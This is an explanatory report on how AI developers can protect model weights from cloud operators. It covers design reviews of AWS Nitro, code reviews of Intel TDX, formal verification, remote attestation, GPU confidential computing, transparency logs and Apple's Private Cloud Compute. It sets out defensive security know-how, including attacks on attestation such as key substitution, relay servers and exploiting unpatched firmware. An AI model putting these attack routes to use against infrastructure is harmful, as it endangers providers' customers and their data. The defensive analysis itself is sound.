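Google commissioned a much narrower review from NCC in 2024. *Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk* (Visinescu, 2024) describes a design review that dealt with one key, which encrypts the data on a type of Google Cloud disk. NCC's task was to check that the key never appears unencrypted in the disk service's infrastructure, and that nobody can save or extract it from the two hardware-protected places allowed to use it. This was narrow enough to examine in 10 person-days, but the answer covers only stored data, not data that a virtual machine has loaded into memory.

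### How AWS describes the results, and what they are worth

When the Nitro report came out, AWS vice-president Liguori wrote in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC had "affirmed our claims". Liguori quoted NCC's qualification, "as a matter of design", and directed readers to the report for its scope and method. AWS also wrote, in a statement reprinted in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, that the report "confirms" that Nitro "by design" gives nobody at AWS a mechanism to access data on the hosts.

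AWS later dropped the qualification. In 2026 another vice-president, Saidi, wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that third parties like NCC "have independently validated our approach". A third vice-president, Wilson (2026), told a conference in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that NCC had "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". Readers could easily take these statements to mean that NCC had tested the servers. NCC is a separate company, but AWS paid it, made the claims and supplied the information. NCC also stated that it gave no assurance about later changes, and by 2026 AWS had reorganised the hypervisor on its newest servers.

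The reviews still give customers a check they could not carry out themselves. An ordinary customer cannot question Nitro's lead engineer or read AWS's internal threat models. Experienced consultants can ask how engineers repair a broken server without logging in, or who can approve new software, and then compare the answers with the internal documents. If the design had relied on a secret emergency login, AWS's engineers would have had to omit it from weeks of discussion and every document they provided.

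The claims are also specific enough to be proved false, unlike a claim that access is limited to authorised staff. NCC wrote that it would not have considered a claim supported if the design had fallen short of it. AWS has since added its restrictions on operators to its service terms.

NCC supported all fifteen claims across the two reports. A provider chooses which claims to submit and can usually decide whether to publish the result, which makes this record less impressive. Neither report mentions a claim that AWS withdrew or reworded during the review.

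### Reviews that test code and machines

NCC's other work for Google shows that reviewers can do more than interview engineers if the client gives them access. NCC received source code and software images when it assessed Confidential Space, a Google service for running sensitive programs in isolation (Gazdag, 2022, *Public Report*). For a newer version in 2025, it mainly tested the running system in a production environment (NCC Group, *Public Report*). NCC also spent 100 person-days on Private AI Compute, which handles AI requests from mobile devices in Google's cloud, and the work included reading the source code of one of the system's servers (NCC Group, 2025).

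Some of the most thorough published reviews concern Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a processor feature that protects a virtual machine's memory from the provider's hypervisor. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel firmware called the TDX module enforces much of this protection, so a mistake in the module could give the provider's operators access to the protected memory.

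Google's engineers first reviewed the module before its release. Google Project Zero (2023) reported 10 confirmed vulnerabilities in the source code, and Intel fixed them all before shipping the first products. Intel has also published the source code, so other researchers can look for mistakes without a cloud provider's permission.

Microsoft later spent four months reviewing version 1.5, with the last two weeks on site. According to an Intel report, the researchers covered most of the code and examined 29 possible lines of attack, focusing on new features such as moving a running confidential virtual machine to another server. They found several vulnerabilities.

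Google then examined version 1.5 over five months in 2025. Its reviewers had a server on which they could run the production firmware and test attacks. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. One allowed a malicious hypervisor to take over a confidential virtual machine completely, and the other four could leak the module's own confidential memory. Intel's account of the project, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. Intel fixed the five vulnerabilities before Google published the details in February 2026.

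Some of these bugs were too small to come up in a conversation about architecture. Swidowski and colleagues noticed, for example, that Intel had corrected one line in a routine that fills memory with a value. The old line did not tell the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, that the routine changes a particular register (a small storage slot in the processor). The compiler could therefore keep using an outdated value. When the reviewers looked for the same mistake elsewhere, they found another bug and similar omissions in several other routines. Even an honest, detailed description of the design by Intel's engineers would have left these bugs out, because the engineers didn't know about them.

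AI is also reducing the work that code review takes. The Google team used its Gemini models to search 97 of the module's functions for a type of flaw that can leak memory when the processor runs instructions ahead of time. The queries took about five hours and produced some 200 reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. After three days of sorting, the team had 16 plausible cases. Intel had already fixed nine of them and acknowledged five of the others were new security problems.

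Even a long code review can miss vulnerabilities. Google found its five in a version that Microsoft had already studied. Google's reviewers could not read the code for MCHECK, a part of Intel's system that checks the processor's configuration, because Intel had not made it available. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced further TDX firmware flaws that could let someone with control of the host decrypt protected memory. Google said it had already updated its servers.

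Google and Microsoft are separate from Intel, but their customers can't regard them as outsiders, because both rent out machines with TDX, which is partly meant to protect customers from cloud providers' staff. Both companies have good reason to find Intel's mistakes before an attacker does. A customer who distrusts them can find more reassurance in the published code, which people with no stake in either company can check.

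### The proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine

In 2026 AWS began to offer evidence from formal verification for part of the Nitro hypervisor. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified in every case the proof covers, whereas tests and code reviews cover only the cases that someone thinks to try or notices.

AWS first made the critical code smaller by moving virtual-machine isolation into a separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the old hypervisor was hard to prove correct because it combined isolation with device drivers and AWS's business logic. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send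 requests to the engine, which checks each one. Operators' commands therefore act on software that can reach customers' data in memory only through the engine.

The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust. For each operation, they specified what must be true before and after it runs. They then used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the code meets these specifications and always finishes without crashing or misusing memory.

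Another proof deals with confidentiality. Suppose an observer cannot tell two states of the system, $s_1$ and $s_2$, apart. They might differ only in the contents of a virtual machine's private memory. The proof establishes that the observer still cannot tell them apart after the system takes another step:

$$s_1 \sim s_2 \implies \mathrm{step}(s_1) \sim \mathrm{step}(s_2).$$

If the observer could now see a difference, the step would have revealed something about the private memory. Amazon Science gives the example of a program that sets a public value to 1 only when a hidden value meets some condition, so anyone who sees the public value learns something about the hidden one. The proof rules out such leaks, except for information that a virtual machine is allowed to release. The team also proved that operations on one virtual machine cannot alter another's private state.

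*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the work in December 2025, when the team had written about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. The total had grown to about 330,000 by the time AWS launched the engine. These figures don't include the engine's own code, and they are a poor guide to how much of the system the proofs cover. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the proofs cover the main operations for managing virtual machines, turning their virtual processors on and off, various utility functions and some of the handling of memory faults. The team still has to verify how the engine manages PCI devices, which are hardware attached to the server, and the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals to virtual machines. Attached devices matter for confidentiality because many can read and write memory without going through the processor.

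Saidi mentions that the proofs also depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware working correctly. The Nitro cards, the EC2 control plane and the system that deploys new software are outside the engine. Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but Chong and colleagues describe the engine more precisely as "a production hypervisor component".

So far, the engine runs only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor, and the first of these machines are general-purpose. The P4, P5, G5 and G6 GPU machines that AWS named in its 2024 statement about accelerators do not use that processor, so an AI developer with model weights on one of them cannot rely on these proofs.

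Outsiders cannot yet check the proofs. AWS has published a white paper on the engine and released AutoCorrode, the general-purpose tools it built for the proofs. At launch, Saidi wrote that AWS planned to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties, but gave no date. Once it does, a reviewer could run the proofs through Isabelle, which would reject any invalid step. The reviewer could then concentrate on whether the specifications match what a customer would expect and whether the assumptions are reasonable. This would require much less trust in AWS's engineers than NCC's interviews did.

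### Connecting the proof to the customer's host

Even if outsiders checked every line, they would know only about the source code. AWS has to compile that code, sign the result, send it to its data centres and load it onto each host. If an engineer replaced the program with a version with one extra command for reading memory, the proof would still be correct, but the host would be running a different program from the one it covered.

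The seventh Nitro claim, that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised service, is meant to close this gap. However, NCC assessed the claim only as a design. A signature shows only that someone with access to AWS's signing key approved the software, and AWS could validly sign an altered version of the verified software.

Customers of Nitro Enclaves, which isolates part of a customer's virtual machine, face the same problem. The service can attest to the software that customers put inside an enclave, but they still depend on the hypervisor underneath. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the outside security firm Trail of Bits, treats the hypervisor as a trusted part of the system: "we must assume it behaves correctly and not maliciously".

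To replace that assumption with evidence, outsiders would need to compile the verified source code themselves and hash the result. The customer's host would then have to report the hash of the software it had loaded, in a signed statement that operators could not forge.

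## Remote attestation and how a customer checks it

In remote attestation, a processor measures the software that a machine has loaded and signs the result with a key that the chip's maker certifies. A customer can check the signed result from anywhere. On most clouds, it covers the customer's virtual machine but not the host. The same processor keeps the host's software out of the virtual machine's memory, so what the host is running matters much less.

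Hardware that protects memory in this way creates a trusted execution environment (TEE). The main versions for cloud servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), both of which protect a whole confidential virtual machine. Google and Microsoft reviewed TDX's firmware.

### What the processor protects and records

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The hypervisor still decides when the machine runs, but an administrator who copies the memory through the hypervisor gets only ciphertext. The hardware also stops the hypervisor from altering the contents unnoticed.

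Encryption doesn't help if the wrong software is inside. An operator could add a staff login to the virtual machine's disk image before starting it, and the processor would protect the altered machine just as well. The processor therefore hashes the first software to load, usually the virtual machine's firmware. On TDX, each stage of the start-up then records the next one in registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

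$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component})).$$

*H* is a hash function, and the bars mean the two values are joined before hashing. Each new value depends on every earlier one, so software that loads later can't remove the record of what loaded before it.

SEV-SNP measures the launch but has no such registers, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out. Something else has to measure the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Google Cloud's machines, a virtual security chip that Google manages measures it, according to *Confidential VM attestation*, which puts part of the evidence under the provider's control. Other systems place the kernel's hash inside the firmware that the processor measures.

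On AMD chips, a small separate processor signs the report with a key specific to the chip and its firmware version, and AMD certifies that key. On Intel chips, a small protected program creates the signing key. Another protected program signs that key with a second key derived from secrets in the processor, and Intel certifies this second key. In both cases, the customer follows the certificates back to the chip maker's own key. That key is the root of trust, meaning the customer has to assume it is trustworthy in order to rely on the rest of the chain.

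These are the parts of a report that a customer needs to check:

| Field | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | Launch digest | The virtual machine's initial contents, mainly its firmware |
| Runtime registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | None | Firmware settings, kernel, start-up options and applications |
| Firmware versions | Security version numbers | Security version numbers | Whether the processor's own firmware has the latest fixes |
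| Debug flag | In the machine's attributes | In the machine's policy | Whether the host may inspect the machine's memory |
| Caller-supplied data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Anything the virtual machine chooses to include |

The last field looks the least important, but it lets a customer tie a report to a particular request and a particular key.

### Releasing the key to a model's weights

Suppose an AI developer wants to run a model on a rented server without letting the provider's operators copy the weights. The developer encrypts the weights on its own computers and uploads the encrypted file. It also builds a disk image that contains the software for running the model but no secrets, and works out which measurements that image should produce. The exchange then goes like this:

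1. The virtual machine starts and generates a new pair of keys. The private key stays in its protected memory.
2. The developer's verifier, a program on the developer's own systems, sends a random number *n* as a challenge.
3. The virtual machine hashes the challenge together with its new public key *pk* and asks the processor for a report containing the result, $\text{SHA-512}(n \,\|\, pk)$. This hash is exactly 64 bytes long, so it fills the caller-supplied field.
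4. The virtual machine sends back the report, the certificates and the public key.
5. If the report passes every check, the verifier encrypts the weight-decryption key to *pk* and sends it.
6. The virtual machine recovers the key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The verifier first checks the report's signature and the certificates behind it. An operator could fake the contents of a report on an ordinary server, but could not sign it with a key that AMD or Intel has certified. The verifier must also check that the chip maker hasn't revoked any of the certificates, in case someone has extracted a key from a chip.

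Next, the verifier hashes its own challenge together with the public key it received, and compares the result with the 64 bytes in the report. An operator can't reuse an old genuine report, because the challenge has changed. The values also won't match if an operator forwards a fresh, genuine report but swaps in their own public key to get the developer to encrypt the weight key to it.

A genuine, fresh report can still come from a processor with outdated firmware. An operator could keep one server unpatched and exploit an old flaw, such as the worst of the TDX bugs that Google's reviewers found. The verifier must therefore reject any firmware version older than the fix.

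The debug flag needs its own check because debug mode lets the host read the machine's memory. The same software can run in both modes, so the measurements alone would not show which mode the machine is in.

Finally, the verifier compares the launch measurement and runtime registers with the expected values. If an operator had added a command that copies the weights to an ordinary disk, the measurements would change and the developer would not release the key.

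Developers do not have to build all of this themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe key-management services that decrypt data only for a TEE that passes attestation. If the cloud provider runs the service, the customer is trusting the provider's verifier. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google's Confidential Space customers can now have Intel check the evidence before the service releases their keys, which makes them less dependent on Google's verifier.

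The AI company Cohere offers an encrypted service in which the customer can do some of the checking. On AMD machines, according to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a program on the customer's computer sends the challenge and examines the processor's report. On Intel machines, Intel's verifier examines the report and issues a signed token that lasts only a few minutes. Short lifetimes matter because the firmware on AMD's security processor can change at any time, as Google Cloud warns. A customer who checks only at launch may later be relying on a version they haven't checked.

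### Extending the evidence to the GPU

Most large models run on GPUs, which are outside the processor's protected memory. On an ordinary server, the host can intercept the weights on their way to the GPU or read them once they arrive. NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its H100 GPU to prevent this. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains the original design.

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100, destroys every other copy, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the chip resets, it creates an attestation key and certifies it with the permanent key. The customer's software sends the GPU a random challenge and gets back a signed report of the GPU's firmware measurements. NVIDIA's online verifier checks the certificates and compares the measurements with reference values NVIDIA has published for that GPU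 model and driver version.

The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a secret session key. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. Both sides count the messages, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded one.

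Confidential mode also restricts other ways of getting information from a GPU. The server's remote-management controller normally has extensive access to the GPU, but in this mode it can read little more than the card's health. The mode also disables hardware debugging and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, so customers need to check which mode they have.

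*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that a hardware firewall, rather than encryption, protects most of the data in GPU memory. The weights are therefore readable inside the GPU, but software on the host can't get to them. This differs from some descriptions of the technology, which say that GPU memory is encrypted too.

Customers need evidence from both the GPU and the main processor. The driver that encrypts the weights runs on the processor, and if it runs in an ordinary virtual machine, an operator can read the session key or the weights through the hypervisor, even if the GPU's report is genuine. The processor's evidence does not show whether the GPU is in confidential mode.

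The verifier therefore needs both reports and evidence that they belong together. The measured software in the virtual machine links them by collecting the GPU's report from the same device with which it shares a session key. Intel (2026) recommends this combined check and can verify up to eight GPUs in one request. Its sample result includes each GPU's firmware and driver versions and shows whether debugging is off, whether the challenge matches, and whether the measurements agree with NVIDIA's.

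These checks can also fail for harmless reasons. Google Cloud lists a known fault in which one GPU measurement doesn't match until the customer fully stops and restarts the virtual machine. A customer who gets used to overriding such failures could easily override one that signals a real problem.

### Several GPUs, whole racks and the cost

The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On the older Hopper generation, a customer had to take all of a server's connected GPUs so that nobody else shared the links. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links and lets a provider divide a server among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran confidential two-GPU groups side by side on a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips, and each group's GPUs were visible only within that group.

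They also found that customers can check each GPU but not Fabric Manager, the program the provider runs to set up the groups and route data through the switches between GPUs. Customers cannot check which version is running or how it has configured the switches. Encryption should limit what an operator could learn by rerouting the data, but the customer has no signed evidence of the route.

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs in one rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection across the whole rack at close to unencrypted speed, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes hardware attestation for it. But one of the challenges listed in an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) was attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. Under Intel's limit of eight GPUs per request,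 a customer would need at least nine requests for one rack, and a way to confirm that all the answers came from that rack.

The cost in speed affects whether customers use any of this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same eight-GPU B200 server with and without protection:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Speed lost |
|---|---|
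| Running a large model, well-tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | About 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | About 10–13% |

Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% when running models on a B300 with default settings. Both teams found that the GPU calculates almost as fast as usual and that most of the delay comes from communication between the virtual machine and the GPU, but they disagree about what slows that communication. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. Each step of the model's output required about 185 commands, so a step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Yin and Wang ruled out this explanation on their machine and traced the delay to small data transfers that took 44 times as long.

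Software changes recovered much of the lost speed in both studies. Yin and Wang regained 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting, and they cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, but they published the losses from standard software as well as the better results. Many of the figures come from single runs, though the large differences are unlikely to be noise.

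Neither team measured traffic between servers. The training figure is therefore weak evidence of the overhead of protecting a frontier training run, which can use thousands of GPUs across many servers.

### Connecting a hash to readable code

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If a provider publishes the hash of its software and the hash in the customer's attestation report matches, the customer knows that the provider is running the published software. That software could still include a login for staff. To rule that out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to software with the published hash.

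Compiling the same source code twice often gives different files, because build tools insert details such as dates and folder names. Developers can remove these differences to create a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An outsider can then read the code, build it, calculate the expected measurement (called a reference value) and compare it with the one in the attestation report.

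An AI developer who builds its own disk image already has reference values for it. Getting them is harder for the layers that other companies supply. Some clouds, for example, put a small piece of their own software, called a paravisor, inside the confidential virtual machine. Rezabek and colleagues note that outsiders can reproduce the paravisor's measurement only if its code is open, and Azure's was not open until Microsoft released OpenHCL.

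GPU firmware is harder still to inspect. NVIDIA signs the reference values, so a match shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but customers can't rebuild it from source. Nertney writes that NVIDIA began encrypting the firmware on an earlier GPU to make it harder for attackers to study, which also makes it harder for customers. Closed NVIDIA firmware poses less risk of operator access than closed software from the cloud provider, because a cloud engineer can't add a back door to firmware that only NVIDIA can sign.

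Even with reproducible builds, a company could publish clean code and secretly sign a different version for one customer's server. Public logs of released software, called transparency logs, make this much riskier for the company. The customer's software refuses any version that isn't in the log, so the company would have to list the altered version where others could find it.

These logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, so that changing or deleting an old entry changes the hash at the top. A customer can confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. The customer must also check that everyone sees the same top hash, or the company could show each customer a different log.

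Cohere combines these methods. It states that the code inside its encrypted service is open and reproducible. It publishes the expected measurements as signed releases in a public repository called Integritee. On AMD machines, the customer's program installs a release only after checking its signature, which ties the release to a public log. Cohere supplies the expected measurements, but a customer can confirm that the open code produces them if someone rebuilds and reads the code.

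### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has applied these ideas on a large scale since 2024 in its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Each server sends the user's device an attestation of its software, and the device can check the measurements against a public transparency log, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. The device makes this comparison automatically.

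Apple also publishes the compiled programs and provides tools for examining them. Compiled code is much harder to read than source code, but outside researchers have found flaws in the system. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one researcher who received $150,000 for a vulnerability. Attestation would not have exposed that flaw, because a server running an approved release produces a valid report even if the release is vulnerable.

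In the original system, Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation could give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A company that controls those keys could, in principle, certify a false server.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a version that spreads this trust across more companies. Some PCC requests now run in Google's data centres, on servers with Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data, the software evidence must rest on at least two roots of trust from different companies. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware it uses, so that nobody can secretly add a server.

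The evidence covers the host as well as the virtual machine. Apple applies its transparency rules to the host's firmware and operating system too, because it does not rely on confidential computing alone to block attacks from the host. Google says that the two companies developed the host software together and that it is open source (Lugani and Narjala). The evidence connects this published software to the machine running it, which is close to the step missing from AWS's proofs for Nitro. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

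For part of PCC, users still rely on an older kind of evidence, an auditor's judgement, rather than a measurement their device can check. Apple commissioned an audit of the controls over its PCC Provisioning System and publishes the results as a SOC 3 report, a short public counterpart to SOC 2.

### Tying the evidence to the connection

A customer can receive a valid attestation report and still send data to the wrong machine. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, encrypts traffic to whichever machine holds the private key for the website's certificate. In many clouds, a gateway outside the TEE holds that key and decrypts each request before passing it on.

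*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker redirects a customer to a substitute server, reads the request, forwards it to the genuine service and passes the correct answer back. The customer sees a valid certificate, valid attestation evidence and a sensible reply, and has no reason to suspect that anyone else read the request.

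The key-release example avoids this attack because the report contains a hash of the virtual machine's public key. Even if an attacker relays the exchange, the developer encrypts the weight key with the real virtual machine's public key, so the attacker can't decrypt it. The same method works for prompts. In Cohere's service, the virtual machine creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation evidence. The customer's program encrypts each request with that key, so the gateway can route the traffic but can't read it. Google has released open-source tools that protect prompts and replies in a similar way.

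Attesting a key that lasts for months is less secure, because an attacker who steals it can set up a server elsewhere, prove that they have the key and present genuine attestation evidence for it. Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, avoids this by using a value that TLS creates afresh for every connection. The customer and the server choose secret numbers *x* and *y*, exchange $g^x$ and $g^y$, and each calculate the shared secret $g^{xy}$. The server's attestation covers the current $g^y$, and the customer's computer holds back its data until the check succeeds. Stealing the website's long-term key doesn't reveal *y*, so the attacker can't pass off their own connection as the attested one.

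The customer still has to check the measurements. If the customer's software accepts any genuine TEE, an attacker can rent a confidential virtual machine, run a program in it that copies every request, and produce a valid attestation for its connection.

### What a successful check establishes

After the AI developer has made every check on the processor and the GPUs, using reference values from code it has read, an operator with full administrator rights on the host can still try to reach the weights in the same ways as on an ordinary cloud server. But the operator gets only ciphertext from reading the virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor, and only the encrypted weights, without the key, from copying its disk through the control plane.

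The operator could also use the control plane to start a second copy of the virtual machine. That copy would create its own keys and would have to pass the same checks before it received the weight key. Even if the developer approved the copy, the operator could not look inside it. If the provider installed management software in the virtual machine, the measurements would change, so the developer would notice the software before sending the key.

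Remote attestation gives much stronger evidence of what operators can access than an audit or a design review. The evidence concerns the machine the customer is using now, and the provider's staff can't produce it by writing a document or answering an interviewer's questions. If the chips and their firmware work as designed, it supports the claim that operators can't read the weights through the host's software. It leaves open the risks from physical attacks, components the provider controls and verifiers the provider runs. Operators can also still shut the machine down, or watch when it sends data and how much.

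The software inside the virtual machine needs as much attention as the protection around it. A program that saved its memory to an ordinary cloud disk after a crash could pass every attestation check, and an operator could then read the weights from the disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite guidelines from the research institute RAND that call for an audit of the code inside the TEE, for models that need the strongest protection, to make sure it does not leak the weights.

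## What attestation leaves to trust in the provider

An AI developer can check every signature and measurement in an attestation report and still depend on the cloud provider. The provider usually supplies some of the software inside the protected virtual machine. It may also sign the report or run the service that checks it, and its staff maintain the building that houses the chip.

### Provider software inside the virtual machine

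Customers choose the operating system and applications for a confidential virtual machine, but the provider normally supplies the virtual firmware that starts them. Many providers also supply a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM), a software imitation of the security chip that records what a computer loads as it starts. On Azure, the vTPM runs inside the paravisor, a Microsoft software layer beneath the customer's operating system.

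The firmware and the paravisor run inside the protected memory, so encryption does not stop them from reading the weights. A customer who can't inspect them has to trust that the provider left no way for its operators to access the weights through them.

Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg (2024), in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, proposed a scale for how much of this software a customer has checked. It starts at level 0, with no attestation at all, and has four levels above that:

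| Attestation level | What the customer has verified | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The processor is genuine and up to date, and its protection is on | Any software could be running inside |
| AL2 | The virtual firmware | The firmware could have started an altered kernel |
| AL3 | The kernel, its start-up options and its first files | Someone could have altered the rest of the operating system |
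| AL4 | The operating system and applications | The approved software could have flaws |

Suppose a developer checks only as far as AL2, and an operator has added a program to the operating system. The program requests a report from the processor containing the operator's public key instead of the virtual machine's. The report is genuine and the firmware measurement is correct, so the developer encrypts the weight key with the operator's public key. As Scopelliti and colleagues point out, the operator can then process everything on an unprotected machine, which leaves the developer no better off than without attestation.

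In March 2024 they examined AMD SEV-SNP machines on the three largest clouds. A customer who trusted the provider's software and measurements could reach AL4 on all three. A customer who did not trust the provider got much less:

| Cloud | Highest level without trusting the provider | Why independent checking stopped there |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | AL2 | The vTPM that measures the kernel ran in AWS's hypervisor |
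| Google Cloud | AL1 | Google did not publish its firmware's source code |
| Azure | AL0 | Customers got only a stored report from start-up and could not tell whether it was fresh |

A year later, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied five services on the same clouds and found that all of them required customers to trust the provider. AWS did best on firmware, because anyone can rebuild it from source and check that it matches the measurement. But AWS passed each customer's disk image through a closed tool that modified it. Customers could not download the modified image, so they would not have known what measurement to expect even if the hardware had measured the operating system.

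On Google's TDX machines, customers also have to trust the virtual firmware. Intel's hardware has registers for measuring the kernel and applications, but the firmware controls what goes into them, and Google had not published the firmware's source code. Malicious firmware could record the hash of the approved kernel and then load a different one, and the registers would still hold the right values, signed with a genuine Intel key.

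Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons why providers keep this control. Supplying firmware can be technically difficult for customers, and governments can press providers to hand over data. Some customers also worry more about each other than about the cloud. Banks that pool records to detect money laundering, for example, may regard the cloud as neutral but want to hide their records from the other banks. Other customers cannot let the provider keep this control. The German certification body gematik requires companies hosting electronic patient records to be technically unable to reach the cryptographic keys.

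Microsoft has since made part of Azure's software easier to inspect. It says its TDX virtual machines are its first confidential computing product to use OpenHCL, its open-source paravisor. Devicebase's *Generally Available* (2026) dates the full release of these virtual machines to February 2026. Outsiders can now read the code that Microsoft says it runs beneath the customer's operating system. To reach a higher level without trusting Microsoft, a customer would also need to build that code, confirm that its measurement matches the one the processor reports, and do the same for any other Microsoft firmware in the machine.

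Progress elsewhere is uneven. A speaker at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, compared several clouds and found that only some include the vTPM in their attestation. The speaker could not establish whether the clouds keep the vTPMs' keys confidential. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) report in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that, in practice, basic attestation mostly covers AL1 and AL2, and only at launch.

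### Evidence that the provider signs

AMD and Intel certify the keys in their own chips, so a cloud operator who wants to forge a report needs a stolen key or the chip maker's help. AWS's Nitro attestation doesn't separate the hardware maker from the operator, because AWS designs the Nitro hardware, runs the servers and certifies the evidence.

Gonzalez explains in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* that the Nitro hypervisor signs a document describing the software in each enclave. The document's certificate expires after three hours and chains to AWS's private root certificate. A valid signature therefore means that AWS's system has attested to the enclave's software.

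In September 2025, AWS (2025) extended attestation to ordinary EC2 virtual machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips. Customers build a disk image with a known measurement, and a virtual TPM called NitroTPM reports whether the running machine matches that measurement. AWS presents this as a way to prove that a customer's own administrators and users have no access.

Attestation provides little evidence about the layers AWS controls. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the hypervisor also signs the NitroTPM attestation document. Two of the document's registers normally cover the earliest start-up code, which AWS supplies, but AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update the code without disrupting customers' checks. As a result, the registers wouldn't reveal a change to that code. No listed register covers the hypervisor either, so a customer can't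 use the document to confirm that a host is running the formally verified Nitro Isolation Engine.

AWS says its customers are already protected from its operators. AWS's *Confidential computing* argues that confidential computing has two purposes: keeping the cloud operator out, and dividing a customer's own system into more and less trusted parts. Nitro is meant to achieve the first on every machine, with no extra software or settings, by limiting what operators' commands can do. Enclaves serve the second purpose, and AWS states that they have the same protection from the cloud operator as a normal Nitro machine.

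This argument is consistent, but it means the attestation adds almost no evidence that operators lack access. A customer who doubts that Nitro keeps operators out cannot resolve that doubt with a document signed by Nitro. The relevant evidence is NCC Group's design review and, on Graviton5 machines since June 2026, the mathematical proofs that InfoQ (2026) highlighted. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of their study because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider.

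AWS can fairly reply that every form of attestation requires trusting someone. Wilson states on a conference slide that "Confidential Computing fundamentally requires trust". *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study by the Athens security firm CENSUS, notes that Intel can derive the private keys that certify its chips' attestation keys. Intel could therefore sign a false report that passes every check. But Intel does not run Google's or Microsoft's servers, so using a false Intel report against their customers would require both Intel's signing power and control of the cloud machine. With Nitro, Amazon has both the signing power and control of the machine.

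### Who checks the evidence

A customer can lose this separation by letting the provider check the report. Azure offers an optional verifier that examines the evidence and returns a signed result. The verifier runs in protected hardware and can attest to its own code, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that the code was closed source, so customers could compare the code's measurement only with a value from Microsoft.

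NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out how the roles should divide when a company runs someone else's model on rented hardware. These are the parties that matter most for the weights:

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | Keeping the machine available and launching it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Checking evidence against the policy and recording each release | Administering the host or virtual machine, by default |
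| Confidential-computing software supplier | Correct software, measurements and security fixes | Model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Model provider | Defining the approved software | The customer company's systems, stored data or logs |

If the cloud company runs both the platform and the key-release service, its staff might be able to get the key to the model weights by changing the release policy, without attacking the processor. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover.

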